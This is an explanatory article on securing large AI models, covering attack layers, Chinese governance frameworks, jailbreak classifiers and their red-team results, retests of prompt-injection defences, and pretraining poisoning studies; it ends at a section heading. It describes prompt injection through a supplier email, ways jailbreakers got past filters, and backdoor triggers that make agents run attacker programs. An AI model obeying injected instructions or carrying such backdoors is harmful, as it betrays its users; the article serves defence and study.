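# Securing large AI models and the chips they run on

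## The layers of AI security and what each one protects

AI security protects artificial intelligence systems and the hardware they run on from people who want to steal, corrupt, misuse or disable them. The field grew out of ordinary computer security and still borrows most of its vocabulary. Today it focuses mainly on large models, also called foundation models, which are neural networks that a developer trains on a very large body of text, images or code and then reuses for many tasks. The best-known examples are language models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen.

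Security engineers protect three properties. Secrecy means that only the right people can read something, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it or its results, and availability means that it works when its users need it. Each property can fail in many parts of a large model, so engineers and regulators divide the path from user to chip into layers and plan the defence of each. One convenient division has five layers (algorithm, data, model, system and application), with the chips underneath.

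### The path of one request

Suppose an employee asks her company's AI assistant to summarise an email from a supplier. The text she types is the prompt. The assistant is an ordinary program that fetches the email, combines it with her prompt and the company's standing instructions, and sends everything to the model as one text. The model has no fully reliable way to tell the employee's words from the supplier's.

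Serving software in a data centre receives the text, queues it with other people's requests and splits it into tokens, the word fragments that a language model handles as numbers. It passes the tokens to accelerators, processors that do the large multiplications a neural network needs; most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The model's weights are the billions or even trillions of learned numbers that make it up. The accelerators keep them in high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory right beside the processor. Running the tokens through the weights gives a probability for every possible next token. The serving software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process, typically several hundred times for a reply of a few hundred words. The reply then returns to the assistant, often through a filter that looks for forbidden content, and the assistant displays it or acts on it, for instance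 by putting a delivery date in the calendar.

This loop does not change the weights, which come from training that ended weeks or months earlier. The developer ran a vast amount of text through the network and repeatedly adjusted the weights so that the network gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. A second, much smaller round of training taught the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Anyone who copies the finished weights file can therefore run the model on other hardware without the developer's filters, and can often remove the refusals with more training.

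### Five layers and their attackers

The algorithm layer is the procedure that turns an input into an output, including the refusals and filters. Security at this layer protects the correctness of the output, and the attacker is usually a user. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or forbidden output. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Both attacks need only the ordinary text box.

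At the data layer, the defender protects the material a model learns from. An attacker can try data poisoning, which means planting text or images in the training set to change how the trained model behaves. Almost anyone can try this on a model that learns from the open web. Poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The defender also needs to keep private training data secret, because a persistent user can sometimes extract personal records from a model or work out whether a given record was in the training data.

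Security at the model layer aims to stop others from stealing or imitating the model. Developers want to keep the weights secret from burglars, their own staff and foreign intelligence services. Competitors can also imitate a model without access to its weights by asking it many questions and training their own model on the answers, which is called distillation.

The system layer is everything that stores and runs the model: serving software, code libraries, model files and servers. All three properties are at risk, and the attackers include network intruders, people who write malicious packages and the owner of a rented machine. The mistakes are often long-familiar ones. *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (中国信息通信研究院, CAICT), a state research institute, describes one in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own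 machines. Ollama opened a network port by default without checking who was connecting, so strangers could reach privately installed copies of DeepSeek.

The application layer is the product around the model, including its mailboxes, files and permissions. It has to protect the user's data and the actions the assistant takes on the user's behalf. The attacker may be a third party who never logs in. For example, a supplier could send an employee an email with a line telling the assistant to forward the employee's other messages. If the model obeys, the supplier has carried out a prompt injection.

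Chip buyers may worry that a processor contains a function its maker has not disclosed, or that a government will block its delivery.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the responses, while a white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute which change to an input would move the output most. A developer that publishes its weights gives everyone white-box access. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and designs the attack against it, so tests that use older attacks are a poor guide to how well a defence will hold up.

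### China's framework, from 1.0 to 3.0

The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* (2024), released in September 2024, is one of the fullest official surveys of AI risks. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, produced it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its use and sorts the inherent ones into three groups. The models and algorithms group includes adversarial attacks and the theft or tampering of parameters, as well as bias, invented facts and outputs nobody can explain. The data group covers poisoning, leaks, unlawful collection and careless labelling. The AI systems group covers flaws and backdoors in toolkits, attacks on computing infrastructure, and supply chain risks.

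TC260's supply-chain entry is unusual because it covers components that never arrive, whereas security checklists mostly treat suppliers as a route for bad components to get in. TC260 wrote that certain countries use technology barriers and export restrictions to disrupt the global AI supply chain, with a risk of "supply disruptions for chips, software, and tools". Export controls, government rules that require a licence to sell such products abroad, therefore count as a security risk of AI itself, on the same list as hacking. In the matching technical countermeasure, TC260 only asks developers to consider the security of their supply chain, track vulnerabilities in hardware and software, and repair them promptly, which helps with faulty parts but does little about missing ones.

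Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards, it added a third family of risks, called "derivative" risks, such as job losses and energy use. It also added five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where an AI system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it. The committee also reorganized its safety guidelines by stage of the life cycle. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* counts more than 30 measures in the guidelines, including being able to return a model to an earlier version during development and checking third-party tools before deployment.

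The larger change for security itself concerned models whose weights anyone can download. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, call Version 2.0 the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. It describes how defects in a base model spread to everything people build on it, and how criminals can retrain the model for their own ends. Sheehan and Singer find the remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how flaws spread. Version 2.0 also went further than its predecessor on weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

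TC260 replaced that edition with version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua. The state broadcaster's account, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), describes its scope as data, algorithms, models, applications and the supply chain, which is close to the five layers. It also quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official of the regulator's technical centre, who acknowledged that routine professional testing still lags for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. A Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, reports that supply cut-offs through export controls remain on the list of inherent risks. It also says the new edition has separate entries for AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) and robots, and asks operators to issue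 each agent its own identity, grant it only the permissions it needs and have a human approve high-risk operations.

None of this is binding by itself. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and ten days after version 2.0 it was looking for organisations to help write one on risk grading. In July 2026, the national standards authority went further on agents and commissioned a mandatory standard for the security of agent applications, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly bulletin from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心, a national engineering centre for industrial-control security.

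### Other maps of the same ground

The five layers are a convention, and real attacks are hard to assign to a single layer. Version 1.0 lists backdoors twice, once as something an attacker injects into a model and once as something hidden in a toolkit, and it lists poisoning, a common way to plant backdoors, under data.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems, instead groups attacks by the attacker's objective: to make a system unavailable, to corrupt its outputs, to extract private information or, with generative models, to get help with a forbidden use. Poisoning doesn't fit into a single category here either, because an attacker can poison data to make a model worse at everything or to plant one wrong answer. Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is closer to a work plan for a company. The China Academy of Information and Communications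 Technology (CAICT) describes it as tying the risks of an AI system to the business processes around it, with checks on where data came from and monitoring of how particular kinds of application behave. CAICT organizes its own scheme by stage, from development to deployment to application.

The number of layers also varies. 赛迪研究院's *端侧大模型安全风险与治理研究* (2025), a think-tank report on models that run on phones and household devices, uses three layers, which are data, model and algorithm. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction instead of by layer: data to data, data to model, model to data, and model to model. Jailbreaks and poisoning fall in the same class because both use data to change what a model does, although an attacker types a jailbreak into a prompt and poisons the training set months earlier.

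Wang and Luan prefer directions because one attack can make another easier. Poisoning can make it easier to find out whose records a model trained on, and an attacker who copies a model can practise on the copy at leisure. One attack can also hinder another, and Wang and Luan cite work in which a planted backdoor made a model harder to copy. Dividing security into layers shows little of this, but it is still useful for assigning work, because the person who cleans training data is rarely the person who patches servers, and each needs to know which attackers to expect.

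### One word for safety and security

Translation blurs the terms further. English distinguishes security, which is protection against deliberate harm, from safety, which is protection against harm in general, including accidents. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全). It is translated as "safety" in the title of the Safety Governance Framework and as "security" in the name of the Cybersecurity committee that publishes it, and the English text of version 1.0 has a section headed "Safety and security risks". When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, 中国信息通信研究院 (CAICT) left the new name in English when reporting the change; the two names would have looked alike in Chinese.

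A paper by Jia Kun and colleagues in a Chinese engineering journal, *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (贾, 张 et al., 2026), sorts 523 cases from 2021 to 2024 by whether an outsider deliberately caused the problem. The cases come from research papers and incident records. In 255 of them the model went wrong unprovoked, for example by inventing facts, and in the other 268 somebody attacked or abused it. The near-even split reflects how the cases were collected, not how often each kind happens. The Chinese text uses *anquan* for both kinds, while the English abstract translates the first as "internal safety" and the second as "application security". This shared word explains why a Chinese document on AI *anquan* will discuss biased hiring software a few lines away from stolen weights.

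### Why stacked defences can fail together

No single defence catches everything, so engineers stack several in the hope that an attack which passes one will stop at the next. They call this defence in depth. Take three defences, each of which misses 10% of attacks. Of 10,000 attacks the first lets through 1,000. If the second misses a tenth of those, 100 are left, and after the third only 10:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

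The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that an attack which has beaten the first defence is no likelier than any other to beat the second. The general formula is

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first did) × P(third fails, given that both did).

If the same 1,000 attacks defeat all three defences, the last two factors are 1 and the stack lets through 10%, so the second and third defences add cost without stopping any more attacks.

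Even a small overlap in what the defences miss can let many more attacks through. Suppose 1% of attacks beat all three defences, and each defence independently misses 1 in 11 of the rest, so each still misses 10% overall. The stack then lets through 0.01 + 0.99 × (1/11)³, or about 1.07% of attacks, more than ten times the 0.1% it would let through if all failures were independent. Only a test of the whole stack would reveal the problem, because each defence tested separately would still stop 90% of attacks.

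Adaptive attackers search for that 1%, and they can keep trying. Even if each attempt has only a 0.1% chance of success, a thousand independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Limiting attempts, or raising an alarm after the first few dozen, can therefore help as much as adding another filter.

Defences that miss the same attacks tend to do so for a shared reason. Three filters trained on the same examples, for instance, will probably miss the same odd phrasing. For models that can operate other software, 贾 and colleagues recommend combining analysis of what the input means, detection of unusual user behaviour, and strict limits on what the model may call. The limits apply regardless of the prompt's wording, so a phrasing that evades the analysis does not help an attacker get around them. An intruder with an administrator's password could still switch off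 all three.

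## The algorithm layer: classifiers that block jailbreaks

Research on attacks at the algorithm layer began with images. By 2014, researchers could make a neural network mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These altered photographs were the original adversarial examples. Some defences against them come with mathematical proofs, which defences for language models lack.

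### Proofs for pictures

The most direct remedy is adversarial training. The developer searches for adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly, which amounts to a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. E is the average over the training pictures. The inner maximum stands for the attacker, who looks for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that raises the loss most. The outer minimum stands for the developer, who adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst cases. In practice the developer takes a batch of pictures, nudges the pixels of each a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, then does an ordinary training step on the altered batch.

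*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) called adversarial training the most successful defence of its kind to date. But adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust. The inner search can miss the worst δ, so the developer learns only that one particular attack failed. Other researchers had already broken many defences that looked sound when their inventors tested them.

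Randomised smoothing does give a proof. Take any image classifier f, make many copies of a picture, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and return the label that f gives most often. Suppose f gives the top label with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the smoothed answer, where

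R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. R is a straight-line distance across all the pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Within that distance, an attacker could change one pixel by about 163 of the usual 255 brightness steps, or a thousand pixels by about 5 steps each.

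The proof uses the worst classifier that fits the two probabilities. With two labels, that classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Moving the picture a distance d towards the boundary lowers the probability of the right label from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). The answer can flip only when this probability falls to one half, at d = σΦ⁻¹(pA). In the example, this distance is again 0.64.

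The guarantee reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand kinds of object, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of clean pictures correctly and had a certified correct answer for 49%. At a radius of 3.0, those figures fell to 44% and 12%. The system can also only estimate pA and pB by sampling, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that ordinary Gaussian noise certifies only a ball-shaped region, equally wide in every direction, although later work has certified some other shapes.

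### Why text is different

The brightness of an image can be changed slightly, but a prompt has no equivalent because tokens are separate items with nothing halfway between them. Adding noise to the vectors that represent words may produce vectors that match no word. The number of tokens changed is also a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Removing "not" from a sentence changes one token and reverses the meaning, while a good paraphrase can replace every token and preserve it. An attacker who alters a photograph usually has to keep it looking normal, but a jailbreak can be ten pages of any text. A proof that covered every prompt within a few tokens of a given one would therefore leave out nearly all real jailbreaks.

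Attackers run into the same difficulty. For images, a simple program that computes how each pixel affects the output breaks defences far more reliably than a person could. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that such programs are slow and unreliable on language models. One well-known method needs 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find a string of 20 tokens, and skilled people routinely do better by trial and error. Developers therefore have to pay people to attack a text defence to find out how good it is.

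### Filters made from written rules

Anthropic has done this on a large scale for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check the inputs and outputs of its Claude models. A classifier here is a language model retrained to score how harmful a text is. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed the filters at requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

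The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemical weapons, explanations of high-school chemistry are permitted and instructions for purifying restricted chemicals are forbidden. Anthropic gives the list to a language model that has not been trained to refuse, and that model writes thousands of requests covering each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Other models then translate and paraphrase this material and rewrite it in the style of known jailbreaks. Another program generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Anthropic adds a large pool of innocent requests so that the classifiers also learn what not to block. If a new danger appears, staff can edit the list and generate the data again without collecting real examples of misuse.

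The input filter checks the whole prompt before Claude answers. Output filtering is harder because users see a reply while Claude is still writing it. At every token, the output filter estimates how likely the finished reply is to be harmful, and the system cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. Because the cutoff can't be undone, the highest score so far determines whether a reply is blocked. Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually changed the training target from the score at each token to that maximum.

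### What the first tests measured

The tests counted universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic reasoned that an amateur weapon-maker would need correct help with many steps and couldn't tell good advice from bad.

Of the 405 people invited to the main test, about 183 took an active part. Participants knew how the system was built and were offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer ten set questions. An answer counted if an automatic grader found in it at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. Participants sent in 113 reports over an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% interval: 3,242 to 7,417). No report showed answers to all ten questions, and nine showed answers to more than six. When the grader required the full detail of an unrestricted model, no report showed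 answers to more than five.

That prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product. The grader was also weak. Sharma and colleagues found that the best reports mostly exploited the scoring, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing answers so long that they included some of the expected details. The filters therefore probably leaked less than the scores suggest, but the test is also weaker evidence about them than its 4,720 hours would imply.

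Anthropic then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it with chemical-weapons questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post accompanying the paper, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which is too few to be statistically significant. Running the filters required 23.7% more computation. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on the earlier version, not the one with this low refusal rate.

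People tested the classifiers again in a public challenge from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four teams then passed them all, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method that Anthropic judged borderline. HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the four teams shared $55,000.

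While the challenge was still running, the software developer and blogger Simon Willison objected to its goal, writing that a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues partly answer this with a rough model of a task with many consecutive steps. They assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, in line with their most successful participant. The chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step task is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But this assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker has no other source of information. Someone with a chemistry degree who needs help with only two steps has a 36% chance of getting both answers, so a partial jailbreak may be enough for them.

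### The cheaper successor

After more testing, Anthropic identified two ways around the original design. Attackers could scatter a forbidden request across a long, innocent-looking text and have Claude reassemble it. They could also get Claude to reply in a code that only made sense alongside the question, which the output filter didn't have access to. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two filters with an "exchange classifier" that scores the reply together with the prompt. It resisted jailbreaks better but took 50% more computation to run, and most of the remaining work went into reducing that computation.

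One reduction in compute came from screening in two stages. A small classifier scores everything, and only what it flags goes to a larger one. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

A linear probe saved even more computation. As Claude produces each token, its layers compute thousands of intermediate numbers. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds the results into one harm score, so it needs no separate language model. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the score over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word does not stop a reply.

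In the final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier). The probe's scores differ more from a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores differ from each other, so pairing a probe with a classifier comes closer to the independence that stacked defences need.

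Red-teamers attacked all four designs, this time with eight questions. An attack counts as a high-risk flaw if it gets at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give on more than five of the eight questions.

| System | Added computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
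| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly costs less to run, but its security gain is less certain because the last row is based on a single flaw. If the final system had flaws at the same rate as the original, red-teamers would find 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none (treating attempts as independent). They also faced different Claude models and, in the later rounds, different questions and bounties. No one in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system either, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues report no such outside result for the final system.

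The comparison of refusal rates needs similar care. The newer paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but its own rebuilt copy of the original filters had a rate of only 0.073%.

These figures come from tests on live traffic in December 2025, when the final system protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. They may not hold for newer models, because the probe reads the internal numbers of one model and Anthropic has to train and test a new probe for each successor.

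### Twelve published defences, retested

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, attacked twelve defences published by other researchers and companies, tailoring each attack to the defence's design. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an assistant reads. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, usually because the developers had tested them on fixed lists of old attacks.

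The retest used several kinds of attacker, matched to the defence. Automated attackers tried an input, then used the defended system's response to improve the next attempt. More than 500 people also took part in a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | above 95%, above 95%, 96–98% |
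| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100%, 96% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | bypassed in every trial, 76–95% |

MetaSecAlign had reported that the standard attacks of the same benchmark succeeded 2% of the time. MELON's higher figure is for an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. The automated search and the human participants competed on a subset of the tasks, where the search succeeded 69% of the time and the humans collectively succeeded every time.

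Nasr and colleagues did not include Constitutional Classifiers among the twelve defenses they tested. The four filters they did include are mostly much smaller models, and they tested those only against prompt injection. Their automated attacker could also see a filter's confidence score after each attempt, which helps a great deal. The 90% figures therefore can't be applied directly to Anthropic's filters. Anthropic's own tests also met much of the standard the paper sets, since they used paid human attackers who knew the design.

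The two sets of numbers also measure different things. Nasr and colleagues measure whether a determined attacker eventually gets through, deliberately ignoring how much computing that takes, while Anthropic counts successes per attempt. A filter with one flaw in 198,000 attempts therefore fails the first, stricter test, even though its success rate per attempt looks excellent. The 2025 system had already failed that test in the public challenge.

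### Is a breakable filter worth having?

Anthropic argues that its filters make successful jailbreaks far harder to find, but it never claimed that they would stop every one. It also argues that in real use it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the filters, investigate them and fix the weakness. A company could also close their accounts. Nasr and colleagues concede part of this, calling filters a useful but limited component that blocks unsophisticated attackers.

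Finding the one flaw in the final system took 30 hours, less than a working week. Account bans would make attacks take much more effort. If a company closed an account after, for example, 100 attempts, an attacker would need nearly 2,000 accounts to find one flaw at the red team's average rate of one per 198,000 attempts.

Jailbreaks that hide their meaning can also make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on hard multiple-choice science questions, where it normally scored 74.2%. Its score fell to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The size of the drop depended on the attack, so a better attack might reduce the model's performance very little.

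The argument is weaker once somebody has found a working jailbreak. The filter does not flag a finished jailbreak, so repeated alarms catch people while they are searching for one but do little against those who copy it. The first person spends 30 hours finding it, and everyone after that can use it with almost no effort. Limiting the damage then depends on how quickly the company learns of the jailbreak and blocks it. A May 2025 update to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invites reports of universal jailbreaks that appear on social media and public forums.

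Bans can also hit innocent users. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a million ordinary exchanges produce 500 refusals, and if real attempts are rare, most of those are false alarms. A company could wait for repeated alarms, but a chemistry student could easily trigger three in an afternoon because false alarms don't fall at random. If they did, an innocent user would have only about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more in 100 requests. Sharma and colleagues saw the rise in false alarms most clearly on chemistry questions, and the successor's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

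It is still unclear how well monitoring and bans work in practice. The public challenge didn't test them. Anthropic kept the filters unchanged all week, and the automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. The challenge therefore showed that people can break the filter when it is the only defense, but not whether the company would have caught them first. The argument also assumes that the developer controls access to the model, which isn't true of a model with public weights, because people can run it without an account.

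### Attack papers and defence papers

Researchers may find attacks more rewarding to work on than defences, since one successful attack is enough to discredit a defence. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) counted the papers cited by 16 systematic reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The gap is widest at security conferences, with 189 attack papers to 90 on defence, while AI conferences are close to even (332 to 297). Zhang blames unequal standards. An attack paper only has to break one system under favourable conditions, but a defence has to hold against every attacker without making the product slow or useless.

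Zhang discusses two good replies. A young field may need to learn how its systems fail before it can protect them. The shortage may lie in engineering, because companies often keep defences that work to themselves. Anthropic's paper on its filters, for example, leaves out certain details for security reasons. The counts also reflect what reviewers chose to cite, which depends heavily on the review's topic.

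The counts for jailbreaks are mixed. Zhang also looked at a wider set of surveys, three of them about jailbreaks. Two cite more attack papers than defence papers (53 to 30 and 41 to 8), and the third cites slightly more defence papers than attack papers (31 to 25). A review of jailbreak filters cites 35 attack papers and 58 defence papers, as its topic would suggest. Whatever the balance, researchers have proposed plenty of defences, and the retest of the twelve suggests that poor testing is a separate problem. Zhang's complaint about favourable conditions also applies to that retest, because it disregards the resources an attack requires. Users would have a better idea of how much protection they are getting if defence papers reported the hours and attempts each break took, as the successor paper does.

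## The data layer: the 250-document poisoning experiment

Developers train language models on far more web text than their staff could read, so poisoned pages can slip in unnoticed. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed share of that text to plant some simple backdoors. Earlier studies had assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1%, which made large models look fairly safe because 0.1% of a huge training set is more text than most attackers could place.

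### A fixed number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a given amount of computing, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

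Each poisoned document opened with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a fixed string) and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Gibberish is harmless, and researchers can measure it as soon as the first round of training ends, whereas a backdoor that unlocks forbidden answers often shows up only after the model has learned to follow instructions.

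The team measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is

exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th of n tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Souly and colleagues compared continuations of 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100 documents the attack failed, so the threshold for this backdoor lies somewhere between the two.

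The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. For the largest model the share is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to reach 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
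| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

A defence designed for attackers who need to poison a fixed share of the training data therefore gets weaker as the training set grows. If the developer of the 13-billion-parameter model tolerated 0.01% bad text, it would let through up to 26 million tokens, or about 15,500 documents, some 62 times the 250 that worked. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution by clean text.

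Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results. In the first, the team took a half-trained open model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the training data, although the attack needed more of them when they were packed closely together. In the second, the team poisoned fine-tuning, the smaller second round of training, so that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

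### What the study left open

The largest model in the study is small by current standards, and nobody knows whether 250 documents would be enough for a leading commercial model. Anthropic describes the backdoors planted in pretraining, the first and largest round of training, as simple ones that trigger "low-stakes behaviors". The Llama backdoor was more dangerous, but planting it requires access to fine-tuning data, which an outsider can't get by putting up a web page. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish behavior in their pretrained models would survive realistic safety training.

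A follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, fills in part of this. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent issue a command to download and run a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful on that prompt if any attempt contained the command.

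With poison at 0.1% of the text, the backdoor survived. One trigger, a kind of file path that can appear in a user's own request, worked on 13.1% of prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. Another trigger, a rare string hidden in material the agent reads, worked on 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5% in the same three models. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same on ordinary tests of ability, so the developer would not have detected the backdoor from those tests.

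The result is worrying, but it does not show that 250 documents can take over an agent. At 0.1% of the training data, the attacker supplied 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as many as in the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 short documents, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the 2025 amount. The rare string then worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They did not test the more effective file-path trigger at that level. All three models also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the rise with size does not show what happens when a bigger model also trains on more clean text.

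### Provenance records and file hashes

A developer can start by recording where and when they got each document. A file hash is a short number computed from a file's contents, and practically any change to the file changes the hash. If a dataset's publisher includes hashes, a developer can tell whether somebody has replaced a file since publication.

Hashes are useful against one known attack. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pages afresh. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can buy some of those addresses and put new text there. A hash check would reject the new text. Computing hashes takes very little computation, but the check also rejects every page whose owner has harmlessly edited it. It misses anything that was already bad when the dataset's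 publisher computed the hash, including an attacker's own web page.

A developer can't detect poison from provenance records either, but the records help with the clean-up. If one document turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find others from the same source and work out which models were trained on them.

Hu and colleagues also suggest favouring trusted sources over anonymous web text. For pretraining, this would mean giving up most of the data. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training set, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. Trusted sources can also be tampered with. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

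### Filtering, deduplication and rewriting

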